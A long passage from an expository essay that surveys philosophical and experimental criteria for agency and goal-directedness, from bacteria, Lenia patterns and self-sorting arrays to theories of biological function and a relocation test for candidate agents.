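In a later paper, *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) separate agency from goal-directedness. They imagine one swimmer caught in a rip current and another who swims out to escape the noise of children near the beach. Both move away from the shore, but only the second is directed by fields inside the body, which might be large-scale patterns of brain activity corresponding to wanting peace and quiet. In general, the more levels of control a system has nested inside it, the more agency it has. A falling rock has almost none. *E. coli* has some, and so does a hurricane,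 because its rotating winds direct the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

One consequence is that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because no external field constrains where it swims. Babcock and McShea endorse this result, and add that too much agency can be harmful, since a bacterium that stays outside the gradient eventually starves. But the result is hard to accept if an agent is something that acts in pursuit of a goal, because a bacterium outside the gradient swims aimlessly, so its persistence toward any particular place would be about zero.

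McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, extends field theory to whole lineages. A trend can count as goal-directed if natural selection keeps directing a lineage toward the same outcome despite setbacks and from different starting points. The field here is the local ecology, which has to change slowly compared with the lineage. The argument rests on the theory rather than on calculated scores. It shows how widely the idea applies if a goal doesn't require a sensor or a nervous system.

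### When the observer doesn't know the goal

Both of Lee and McShea's measures require a known goal that lies outside the system, stays in place and attracts the system. They don't cover a rabbit running from a fox, and they would be hard to apply to thoughts that nobody else can observe. The system also has to respond the same way throughout the trials, so the result could be meaningless if an animal learned during them.

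An observer who didn't know the goal could try many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. But several candidates may have the same persistence. For a bacterium that has reached neither of the two goal lines, any move toward one is also a move toward the other. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the general problem of how to tell whether a system is directed at one goal or at a more specific one.

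Few if any later studies seem to have calculated P and Q, but researchers use related measures under other names. *Adult zebrafish can learn Morris water maze-like tasks* reports how often fish in a virtual maze faced a safe zone and compares this with 1,200 simulated random trials. Simulation is a practical way to estimate chance performance when the space is too complicated for a simple calculation of R.

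*Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* measures the straightness of trained amoebae's paths by dividing the distance between their start and end points by their length. The median was 0.555 for one species and 0.681 and 0.688 for two others. This ratio resembles Q but doesn't require a known goal. An amoeba that crawled straight to the wrong place would also score high, so the ratio must be combined with separate evidence about where the cell was heading.

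A language-model agent doesn't move through physical space, but it can face setbacks. In one task in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), the model has to build a tower from 15 blocks, but the tower collapses once it reaches a certain height. The model can then give up or start again. Trying again is closer to the everyday meaning of persistence than P is, but repetition alone is weak evidence of deliberate effort because it could also be habit. For a task in which models can keep taking measurements, the same paper warns that a model may get stuck producing the same output.

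### Optimizing systems

Another approach is to start a system in many different states and see where it ends up. This follows from *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020), which defines an "optimizing system" as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while it is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one.

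This approach can reveal a possible goal the observer hadn't guessed, which Lee and McShea's measures can't do. But it may not reveal which part of the system, if any, is the agent. Flint treats builders, their materials and the building site as a single system that tends toward a finished house. The definition also covers a tree, which grows toward its full size but has no separate part that does the optimizing.

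The ball also qualifies, together with the valley or bowl it rolls in. *Defining optimization* also accepts that very simple systems like this are optimizers, but regards them as uninteresting. Flint distinguishes systems by robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large these can be. The ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but not if someone puts a barrier in its way. A capable robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the system that includes the robot is more robust. The ball therefore ranks low on robustness, although it ranks high on P and Q.

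Flint also considers retargetability, or how easily a system can be redirected. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place, and it will then pursue the new target just as robustly. No comparably small change would make a ball roll reliably to a different part of the valley. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells. *Mind Everywhere* similarly includes openness to a change of goal in its definition of plasticity.

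Flint uses retargetability to compare optimizing systems but doesn't require them to have it. As a test, it would separate the thermostat from the ball, even though both score nearly perfectly on P and Q. Changing one stored number gives a digital thermostat a new target temperature, whereas moving the ball's resting place requires tilting or reshaping the bowl. A language-model agent may be even easier to redirect, since a user can often do it by changing a sentence in the instructions.

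A system could pursue a goal robustly and still be hard to redirect if the goal depended on its whole structure, but some simple devices are easy to redirect. For example, a marble run can have a lightweight gate that sends every marble to one of two cups, wherever the marble enters. A slight push on the gate changes where all the marbles end up, but few people would call the marble run an agent.

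## Perturbation experiments on artificial life and other unusual systems

An experimenter can push, heat or cover a solid object such as a thermostat, a bacterium or a marble. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computer simulations and other artificial media, have run similar experiments on systems without solid bodies, including moving patterns on a grid and lists of numbers. The researchers know every rule these systems follow, so no undiscovered mechanism can explain a surprising result.

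### Lenia patterns and hidden regions

In the cellular automaton Lenia, every cell on the grid has a value between 0 and 1. At each step, a cell takes a weighted average of the values within a certain distance and then changes its own value:

new value = old value + Δt × G(average), kept between 0 and 1

Δt is the size of the step, and G, the growth function, sets the direction and speed of the change. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which G is 1 when the average matches a preferred value and falls towards −1 on either side of it. A cell therefore grows if its surroundings are neither too empty nor too full, and fades otherwise. Many rules lead to an empty grid or to growth without limit. Under a few, a compact pattern keeps its shape as it moves across the grid, with cells growing at the front and fading at the back.

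Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested four of these patterns by hiding parts of the grid from them. A cell near a hidden region averages only the cells that remain visible, with their weights scaled up to compensate. If a cell's average is 0.15 and empty cells carrying a fifth of the weight are then hidden, the average rises to 0.15/0.8, or about 0.19. If the rule favours averages near 0.15, the cell will now grow less or start to fade. Hiding even empty space can therefore disturb a pattern before the pattern reaches the hidden region.

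The team designed ten layouts of hidden regions. They started each pattern at the centre of every layout, once facing each of 360 directions, and simulated each run for 2,000 steps. This made 3,600 runs per pattern.

The pattern has no fixed outline, so they also needed a rule for deciding when it had recovered from a disturbance. They listed its cell values from highest to lowest and compared this list with a typical one, based on 5,400 snapshots of the undisturbed pattern. A pattern counted as recovered if the difference, averaged over five consecutive frames, was within the range seen in the snapshots. It counted as dead if its values added up to less than 0.01. The other outcomes were runaway growth and a change into another shape. The comparison doesn't account for where the cells are, so a scrambled pattern with the right values would pass, but the team reports that it reliably separates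 the outcomes that matter here.

Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from hidden regions, although the rules don't specify this behavior. Orbium, which survived longest on average, travelled straight until a hidden region came within range of its cells, then turned away, more sharply as it got closer. A second pattern often skirted along the edge. A third sometimes collapsed into a pulsating shape when it met a hidden region head-on, then set off in the opposite direction. The fourth usually died when it met a hidden region. Cool and colleagues call the avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown.

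To find out how the patterns turn, they placed a hidden patch of three by three cells on a pattern's body, testing one point at a time. A patch on the right flank generally made the pattern turn left, and vice versa. The patches that caused the sharpest turns lay next to those that killed the pattern, and a sharp turn always came with a slow recovery and a badly distorted shape. In the fourth pattern, patches almost anywhere along the front were fatal, which explains why it died instead of turning.

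The rules of Lenia treat all directions alike, so a pattern may regain its shape after a disturbance without regaining its heading. This symmetry explains why a pattern can turn, but not why it turns away from the danger rather than towards it. Cool and colleagues accept that the direction of the turn is just a property of each pattern and could have been different.

The word "fear" suggests that the pattern detects missing information and responds to it. But the weighted average is both a cell's only source of information and the process that holds the pattern together, so an experimenter can't block it without damaging the pattern. This rules out the last step of Powers's test, which is to block the sensor and leave everything else working, as it did for the ball in the bowl. Cool and colleagues also suggest a simpler goal, persisting as a recognisable pattern, and the evidence for that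 is better. The turning could then be a by-product of the pattern recovering its shape.

Even this simpler goal would not count under Busseniers and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to use energy to stay far from equilibrium, since Lenia has no quantity that corresponds to energy. Cool and colleagues object that such a requirement excludes a system no matter how rich its behaviour is. They would rather place the ball and the Lenia pattern on one scale by the complexity of their responses to disturbance, but they have not yet worked out how to measure that complexity.

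### Searching for patterns that survive obstacles

Cool and colleagues took their four patterns from an existing catalogue. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, instead built a program to search for robust patterns. They gave Lenia a second layer of cells that acts as solid obstacles. A pattern can register an obstacle only by touch, when the collision deforms it.

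The search program picks a target position on the grid and adjusts the rule and the starting pattern so that the pattern ends up closer to the target after 50 steps. It reuses successful settings to attempt targets farther away, and eventually targets among randomly placed obstacles. Hamon and colleagues then checked which of the resulting patterns moved and stayed in one piece for longer than the training runs. They tested those patterns on new random obstacle layouts, and called a pattern a "sensorimotor agent" if it survived more than 95% of them.

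Over ten runs, the program produced 1,600 settings, of which 486 gave moving patterns and 261 gave sensorimotor agents. With the same number of simulations, about 117,000, random search found only 30 moving patterns, 20 of which passed the obstacle test. The program was therefore much better at finding moving patterns, but those it found were no more likely to pass the obstacle test (54%) than those from random search (67%). The program's patterns did move faster among obstacles.

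The ten best patterns also survived many conditions that the search had not included. They nearly always survived grids with up to 48 obstacles, and they kept their shape when only a random share of the cells changed at each step. Fast-moving obstacles and strong noise were more likely to destroy them.

However, the targets belonged to the search program, and the obstacle test measures survival and movement, not whether a pattern reaches a particular place. A hockey puck on smooth ice would pass a similar test, since it slides, bounces off obstacles and keeps its shape. But the puck is rigid, whereas the Lenia pattern has to rebuild itself at every step. The result is therefore better evidence of self-maintenance than of a goal beyond it.

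Lenia patterns are also easy to steer. Cvjetko and colleagues trained a controller to change their direction by adding or removing small amounts of cell value, and people used it to guide patterns through mazes. Under Flint's idea of retargetability, this would count as evidence of goal-directedness, but a new heading is not necessarily a new goal. If another disturbance turns the pattern again, nothing brings it back to the heading the controller gave it.

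### Taking the long way round

A more demanding test for a goal is whether the system will take a detour to reach it. The psychologist William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo. If a card covers the poles of a magnet, the filings press against the card and never move around its edge to reach the magnet, whereas Romeo will find another way to reach Juliet if a wall stands between them. By this criterion, a system that temporarily moves away from its goal in order to reach it does more than follow a local gradient.

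In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) argues for the criterion using the example of a ball on a slope. The ball rolls down until every direction leads up and stops there, even if there is a deeper dip nearby. If an observer sees an object climb out of a dip, gravity and the slope can't fully explain the movement, so some other variable must be affecting it. Watson treats this variable as internal to the system if the observer's description of the surroundings leaves it out.

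The system must also end up somewhere better than a simple ball would. Its detour must depend on the particular landscape, because an object that jumped about at random would sometimes land in a deeper dip. According to Watson, if a system meets both conditions, its internal state carries information about the world, and the improvement in the outcome measures how useful this information is.

An ordinary ball with momentum can seem to meet these conditions. Suppose it starts at a height of 50 centimetres on a track with a first dip at 20 centimetres, a hump at 30 and a second dip at 0. In honey, the ball would stop in the first dip, but in air it has enough speed to roll over the hump and into the second dip, where friction eventually stops it. Watson accepts that this ball is slightly above zero on the scale of agency. Its speed reflects the slope it has already rolled down, which is useful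 information if the track generally continues downward. But momentum records only one direction, and the ball loses that record when it turns around.

If the two dips are exchanged, the ball rolls through the deeper one, climbs the hump and may come to rest in the shallower one. The momentum that previously carried it to the deeper dip now carries it past, which shows that the ball was not seeking the deeper dip. An experimenter can therefore strengthen the criterion by moving the goal and checking whether the detour changes to match.

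Whether the ball takes a detour also depends on what the observer measures. Its height falls, rises and falls again, but its total energy, which includes the energy of its motion, only falls, because of friction. Measured by total energy, the ball never moves away from its resting state. Watson accepts that agency in this sense depends on which variables the observer includes.

Watson judges whether one outcome is better than another by looking at the parts of the system. For example, many balls might each sit on their own slope, with links between them that prevent some from rolling all the way down. A different arrangement is better, judged by the parts, if it lets more of the balls get lower. The whole then has more agency than its parts. This gives a definite way to compare levels of organisation, such as a body and its cells, but Watson concedes that it still assumes a goal for each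 part.

### Arrays that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for detours in a very simple system, a list of numbers that a computer sorts. Normally, a single program moves all the numbers, but in their version each number follows its own rule. In the version based on bubble sort, a number swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, and with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller. They also made some numbers defective, or "frozen". Some frozen numbers could be swapped by a neighbour but could not start a swap, and others could not move at all.

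The self-sorting arrays handled defects better than the usual programs did. With one frozen element that others could still move, the bubble-sort version averaged no errors. With three frozen elements that others could not move, it averaged 5.37 elements out of order, and the selection-sort version averaged 2.91.

Zhang and colleagues defined sortedness as the percentage of elements that are in the right order relative to the one before. It sometimes fell before rising further, and they scored these episodes as delayed gratification:

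D = (later rise in sortedness − earlier fall) / earlier fall

If sortedness falls by 4 points and then rises by 5, D is 0.25. Because a random process would also have setbacks, they checked whether D depended on the number of frozen elements. For bubble sort, D rose from 0.24 with no frozen elements to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. They concluded that bubble sort and insertion sort backtrack more when there are frozen elements to get around.

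However, D was well above zero even when there were no obstacles. It is also a ratio of gain to loss, so it can rise because the setbacks get smaller. A fall of 1 point followed by a rise of 2 gives a D of 1, four times the score in the earlier example, with much less backtracking. The upward trend alone therefore does not show that the arrays took more detours.

A simpler explanation is that sortedness can fall even while the algorithm is making progress. Take the list 3, 4, 1, 2, in which two of the three neighbouring pairs are in the right order. Bubble sort can swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 3, 1, 4, 2, with only one pair in order. Three more swaps sort the list, so sortedness falls and recovers without any defect. But if the observer counts every pair of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours, the count falls by one with each swap, from 4 to 0.

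Each swap of two neighbours in the wrong order corrects that pair and leaves the relative order of every other pair unchanged, so the number of out-of-order pairs falls by exactly one. Frozen elements can prevent some swaps but can't raise this number, so it never rises under bubble sort or insertion sort, the two rules for which the study reports context-sensitive detours.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the rules contain no instruction for dealing with defects and no check on whether a move has helped, and they find it remarkable that such rules produce detours. But without any such check, nothing in the array responds to its overall order, so there is little reason to think that the array gives up order now to gain more later.

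Zhang and colleagues also mixed elements that followed different rules, and found that elements with the same rule tended to cluster for part of the sorting. When they mixed bubble sort with selection sort, the share of elements next to one of the same kind peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where both kinds followed the same rule. Some rules move elements into place faster than others, which they suggest may explain the clusters. A forum post by vladiim, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, passes on an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall that once each element acts for itself, the experiment is no longer about the original algorithm. The objection is fair for the clusters, but it doesn't account for delayed gratification, which the study also found in the conventional programs.

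### Agency as an experimental question

The biologist Michael Levin took part in both the sorting study and the study of hidden regions in Lenia. Both studies belong to a wider programme that Levin and the ethicist David Resnik defend in *Mind Everywhere*. Levin and Resnik hold that experiments should decide whether something is an agent, and how capable it is, whatever it is made of. In their view, someone who says that a tissue has a memory is predicting that methods developed for studying memory will help researchers control it. Researchers have to test such claims by disturbing the system, because observation alone can't show whether it has an ability. The minimum for agency is some persistence and plasticity, which a thermostat has and a piece of granite lacks.

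The programme's best examples come from living tissue. Zhang and colleagues describe tadpoles whose facial features experimenters had scrambled. As the tadpoles turned into frogs, the features moved to their normal places. Levin and Resnik describe flatworms whose heads degenerate in water containing barium. The worms then change the activity of a handful of genes and grow new heads that tolerate barium. This is more impressive than ordinary healing because barium appears to be a new problem for the worms.

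Levin and Resnik also propose a practical measure, which compares the result with the effort and information an experimenter puts in. In one experiment, a 24-hour treatment led to a year and a half of leg regrowth, without anyone directing the individual cells. But an avalanche set off by a shout would also score highly on this measure. Leg regrowth differs because it leads to a particular structure, so the measure has to be combined with evidence that the system can reach the same result despite disturbances.

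Levin and Resnik answer the objection that cells merely follow the laws of chemistry by pointing out that brains do too, so a chemical explanation can't by itself show that a system has no goals. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that any particular tissue has goals. They also respond to the objection that they mistake complicated or unpredictable behaviour for intelligence. They agree that complexity is not enough and insist on experiments that demonstrate specific abilities. When asked whether they want to discard existing explanations, they say that natural selection or simple feedback may be enough in many cases.

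A description can also be useful without being literally true, like the electrician's account of lightning, and this is a harder problem. For Levin and Resnik, the main reason to accept a description is that it helps with prediction, control and new research. They think detecting agency depends on the observer, whereas Dennett held that predictive success is an objective fact. Their emphasis on future discoveries also delays a verdict, since they acknowledge that it can take decades to recognise how productive a framework has been.

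### Information in both directions

Instead of looking for a sufficient sign of agency, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, asked what a system must have in order to regulate anything. They considered a task with two equally likely challenges, each of which requires a different response. A sensor registers the challenge, its state affects an action, and the action produces a response in the surroundings. They proved that if the system gets the response wrong in a share ε of cases, and ε is below one half, each of the three links must carry at least this much information:

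1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

Here h(ε) is the uncertainty that remains about the challenge. A system that always responds correctly needs a full bit across every link, while one that succeeds 78.8% of the time needs at least 0.25 bits. Information has to flow into the system and back out to its surroundings, hence the proposal's term "exchange".

The condition rules out a heater on a timer as a regulator of room temperature when the weather is unpredictable, because the timer receives no information about the temperature. It doesn't rule out a dormant seed or a hard shell, since one fixed response can protect against every challenge. It also doesn't apply if the challenges are predictable, so the timer might work well where every night is equally cold.

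A system can meet the condition without regulating successfully, as LuValle and colleagues showed with two simulated controllers. One responded correctly and the other did the opposite, like a thermostat with its heater wired in reverse. The same amount of information passed through both (0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits across the three links), but the first succeeded in 78.8% of cases and the second in 21.2%.

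They also measured the flow of information in simple cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is either 0 or 1. They treated ten cells as the candidate agent and the other 200 as its environment, then flipped single cells and recorded how far the effects spread over the next 32 steps. Their coupling score is:

C = S × (X + Y)

X measures effects that pass outward, Y measures effects that pass inward, and S measures how long a change inside the ten cells lasts there. All three depend on where the observer draws the boundary. A rule scores zero if it turns every cell to 0, if it leaves every cell unchanged (because nothing crosses the boundary), or if it shifts the whole row sideways (because nothing stays inside). But 1,625 of the 2,000 pairs of rules tested scored above zero, even though none had a task to perform.

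A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because the theorem concerns a defined task and does not apply to these scores. If the ten cells quickly repaired every flipped cell, S and therefore C would be zero, even though a feedback test is meant to detect the correction of disturbances.

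## Function and self-maintenance: evidence from origin and organisation

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Both effects are regular, but biologists say the heart is for pumping and treat the sound as a by-product. The function of a part or trait is what it is for, as opposed to everything else it does. Telling functions from by-products in an unfamiliar system might help an observer work out the goals of the system as a whole.

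Removing a part to see what fails does not reliably show what the part's function is. Removing an animal's heart ends both its circulation and its heart sounds, so the test does not show which of the two is the heart's function. Cummins (1975) points out in *Functional Analysis* that an animal that loses its left kidney gets by on the right one, although the left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood. Philosophers have therefore looked for a part's function in its history, in its contribution to some ability of the whole, or in how it helps to keep the whole going.

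### Functions from natural selection

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a part has a function if it is there because of something it does. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood, not because they make a sound. *Functions* (Godfrey-Smith 1993) regards much of the next twenty years' work as refining this idea. Cummins objected that a heart's pumping does not help bring that heart into existence.

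Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) avoids this problem by looking at earlier hearts. Under the definition she first gave in a 1984 book, a part has the function of producing an effect, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier parts that had that effect and it exists partly because they did. This heart exists partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and pass on the genes for hearts.

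To use this as a test, an observer picks an effect of a part, finds out whether the part's predecessors had the same effect, and asks whether that effect helped them spread. The last question is hard because earlier hearts made a thumping sound as well as pumping blood. To rule out the sound as a function, the observer needs evidence that a silent heart would have spread just as readily if it had pumped equally well.

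Something can also inherit a function from whatever produced it. Millikan holds that artefacts, customs, learned behaviours and people's conscious intentions all have functions. On this view, a thermostat of an entirely new design would have the function of regulating temperature because its designer made it for that purpose.

On this account, a trait can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, and a mating display that attracts nobody is still for attracting a mate. The bird of prey that only ever wounds its victims was a difficult case for feedback tests. Here, if its ancestors survived by killing prey, its attacks are for killing, even though it never kills anything.

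Wright and others objected to building evolution into the definition, because William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is defining what a function is, not what people have in mind when they use the word. People could talk about water long before they knew it was H₂O. Harvey's success still matters for testing, because it shows that an observer can identify a part's function without knowing its history. Millikan agrees that present structure is excellent evidence of function. She compares it to litmus paper turning red, which is evidence of acidity but not what acidity is.

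### Functions from present organisation

For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. The observer chooses a capacity, breaks it down into simpler ones, and identifies which of these the part supplies. The heart functions as a pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste. The evidence comes from how the system works now, so the method suits brains, as well as devices that archaeologists dig up without knowing who made them or why.

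On Cummins's account, a part's function depends on which capacity of the system the observer chooses to explain. The circulatory system can produce a throbbing noise, and the heart supplies the beat, so making that noise would count as a function of the heart. Cummins replies that this analysis explains very little, because it traces a rhythmic noise to a part that makes a rhythmic noise. A worthwhile analysis shows how simple parts, organised in an elaborate way, produce a sophisticated ability of a different kind. He accepts that how worthwhile an analysis is remains a matter of degree. If heart sounds helped explain some psychological ability, making them would be a function relative to that ability.

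Millikan objects that Cummins's method gives clouds the function of producing rain in the water cycle, although they have no purpose. The method also requires a part to be able to do its job, so a heart too diseased to pump would no longer have the function of pumping. The method is useful for finding out what parts do, but it can't by itself show that they have a purpose.

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno (2009) developed an account that singles out one capacity, self-maintenance, the activity by which a system maintains the conditions of its own existence. Barandiaran and Rama apply this approach to the heart in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. The lungs, liver and blood vessels depend on the heart's pumping, and the heart depends on them, but none of them depends on the sound it makes. The other organs need blood at a certain rate, and a failing heart doesn't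 meet that standard, regardless of what its ancestors did. An experimenter could look for these dependencies by slowing the heart slightly, recording which organs suffer, and then checking whether trouble in those organs affects the heart.

Traits that serve only reproduction are difficult for this account to explain. A mating display uses energy and may attract predators, so it does little to maintain the animal that performs it. Defenders can treat parents and offspring as one self-maintaining system spread over time, but then an observer has to study more than a single animal.

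### From function to agency

A heart has a function on all these accounts, but few people would call it an agent. A function belongs to a part of something larger. A worker bee can have a function in a hive, but on Cummins's account the hive has one only as part of a larger system. Showing that a part has a function therefore doesn't show that it has goals of its own.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, propose three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent:

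- Individuality: the system's own activity sets it apart from its surroundings. Gas in a container fails because only the container holds it together.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of its interaction with its surroundings. A kitten fails while its mother is warming it, even though the warmth is good for it.
- Normativity: the system regulates the interaction according to norms that come from its own organisation. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease fail, although the person's body produces them.

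A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three if its metabolism helps to control its swimming. A heart is active but does not meet all three, because the body builds and feeds it and sets the standard for how well it should pump.

The asymmetry condition is the hardest to pin down. The source of the energy can't settle the matter, as the soaring bird showed. Nor can statistical measures of influence, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way for most of the drop. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead for a system that changes the conditions of its own interaction:

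dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and its surroundings affect each other. The third is one-sided because the system changes some of the conditions, p, during a period T. For example, when a person dives off a cliff, their muscles end the contact with the ground, and gravity then pulls them down. If the edge of the cliff crumbles, the contact also ends, but not because of anything the person does.

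The full definition from Barandiaran and colleagues starts with a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network is an agent if it changes its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of these processes. Checking this requires evidence about how the system works inside, and Barandiaran and colleagues consider behaviour alone a much weaker basis for a verdict.

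The boundary of such a network can be hard to identify. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* (Militello, 2019) describes *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a single-celled organism that lives in the gut of termites. It has four flagella (whip-like threads) of its own, but bacteria attached to its surface propel it. When researchers killed or inhibited the bacteria, it could no longer move. The swimming helps maintain the whole association, so the association is a better candidate for the agent than either partner alone. Honeybees raise a similar problem. A worker that stings a mammal usually dies, so the sting does not help maintain the worker, but it may help maintain the colony.

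The definition doesn't require an agent to be alive. The processes could be chemical reactions, but they could also be habits or patterns of brain activity that keep one another going. Tomczyk uses this in *I Act Therefore I Live?* to ask whether groups and combinations of people and machines can be autonomous agents.

### From start to finish

Barandiaran and Rama apply the same approach to single actions. They reject the idea that a goal is simply the state in which a system ends up. Such a system could never fail, because any end state would count as its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. They look for goal-directedness in how an action unfolds:

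1. Initiation: the goal has to shape the action from the start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note wasn't walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
2. Modulation: the system can correct for small disturbances, and can switch to another method if something blocks the first one.
3. Termination: after succeeding, the system moves on to another goal. After failing, it tries again in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or gives up and turns to something that fits its other goals.

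A washing machine stuck repeating its cycle fails the last of these. Repetition can also be sensible, as when someone knocks several times on a door, so an observer would need to check whether the knocking stops when the door opens.

A system can meet these criteria without achieving its goal. In a well-known experiment, an adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama interpret this to mean that the infant still wants the toy, but the practised movement no longer serves that goal. An observer who recorded only the last reach might conclude that the goal was place A.

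An experimenter could check much of this from behaviour alone. A language-model agent that drops a failing method, tries another and moves on once it has finished a task seems to meet the criteria. But Barandiaran and Rama also require the action to belong to a fragile network of habits that maintains itself. A robot without such a network may halt after completing a task only because it has reached the end of its instructions, and success or failure makes no difference to it. This further requirement, more than the pattern of behaviour, excludes such machines.

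### Eight criteria at once

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, combine evidence from history and present organisation. They want to show that a whole organism can cause its actions, rather than only its parts or its surroundings. They propose eight criteria:

1. Thermodynamic autonomy: a boundary helps to keep the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings.
2. Persistence: the system lasts long enough to have effects.
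3. Endogenous activity: some of its activity starts from within.
4. Holistic integration: its parts constantly influence one another.
5. Low-level indeterminacy: the state of its smallest parts doesn't fully fix what happens next.
6. Multiple realisability: different microscopic arrangements can have the same effect.
7. Historicity: evolution or learning has shaped its responses.
8. Agent-level normativity: events are good or bad for the system as a whole.

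Each criterion is a matter of degree, so the result is a profile rather than a single verdict. *E. coli*, for example, shows some integration because its metabolic state affects how it responds to food. Like Barandiaran and colleagues, Potter and Mitchell don't limit agency to living things.

Low-level indeterminacy is hard to use in a test. In the basic version of Lenia, the rule fixes every future state of the grid, so a pattern would fail this criterion however it behaved. A tiny amount of true randomness could remove the objection without making a visible difference. Potter and Mitchell also call each criterion necessary, which makes it unclear whether a high score on one can compensate for a very low score on another.

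### The relocation test

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer biologists a simpler test, published in May 2026. It is a thought experiment in three steps:

1. Fix the entity's normal environment, meaning the things with which it routinely exchanges material, energy or information.
2. Imagine isolating the entity and putting it down at random somewhere in that environment.
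3. Ask whether it would maintain itself and, where applicable, reproduce.

If the entity can do this only when it occupies a particular place in a larger system, any goal is more likely to belong to the larger system. Bourrat and Barron reach the following verdicts:

| Entity | What happens after the move | Candidate for having goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Human gene | The cell generally doesn't copy it, and may destroy it outside the nucleus | No |
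| Human chromosome | It can replicate if it is still in the nucleus, but not elsewhere in the cell | Only relative to the nucleus |
| Retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that can spread copies of itself through the genome | Some types code for the enzymes they need, while others rely on enzymes from those types | Yes, if the enzymes are available |
| Cell | Free-living cells thrive and many body cells survive, but long motor neurons soon die | Often |
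| Organ | It usually dies unless someone reconnects it to the blood supply and other systems | Rarely |
| Organism | It usually survives and reproduces | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | It continues to grow and reproduce, as when beekeepers move whole hives | Yes |

Passing the test makes an entity only a candidate for having goals. Bourrat and Barron deliberately leave open whether it has them, because that would mean settling whether a bacterium, for instance, represents its surroundings or a state it is trying to reach. They also consider only survival and reproduction as goals, so a cheetah's passing doesn't show whether it is chasing a particular gazelle.

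The verdict also depends on the chosen environment, as the chromosome example shows. Lab-grown meat is tissue that grows outside a body, but Bourrat and Barron argue that it is not a counterexample, because it would die if someone put it down at random in the laboratory, away from the equipment that sustains it.

The role of reproduction is less clear. A mule can maintain itself but is almost always sterile, so whether it passes depends on whether the test requires reproduction. Outside biology, where Bourrat and Barron don't apply the test, an observer would also have to distinguish self-maintenance from durability. A marble survives being moved, but it does nothing to keep itself in existence. A Lenia pattern can rebuild itself anywhere on an empty grid, so it would pass the self-maintenance part more convincingly.

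Describing a system in terms of purposes can be useful even when the system is not a candidate for agency, as in the electrician's account of lightning, but Bourrat and Barron warn that such descriptions can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which obscured how much the workers collectively control her.

### An organism of unknown history

Suppose explorers find an organism on another planet and know nothing about its ancestors. Under Millikan's definition, its parts have functions only if they have the right history, which the explorers can't observe. They could follow Harvey and infer that history from how well the parts fit together. Millikan argues that nothing nearly as complex and well fitted for survival as a person has ever existed without such a history. This is good evidence about familiar life, but the rule is less certain to hold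 on another planet or in a computer simulation.

The explorers could apply Cummins's method at once, to any capacity they wanted to explain. The self-maintenance account and the three conditions for agency also require no knowledge of the organism's history, but the explorers would have to find out which processes in the organism support which others. They could not fill in the historicity part of Potter and Mitchell's profile unless they saw the organism learn.

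The relocation test has a problem at its first step. Explorers who took the organism from the bottom of a deep ocean might release it near the surface, where it would die. Its death would show that they had misjudged its normal environment, not that it was merely part of something larger.

### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turned a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him, known as Swampman. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson would have, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything.

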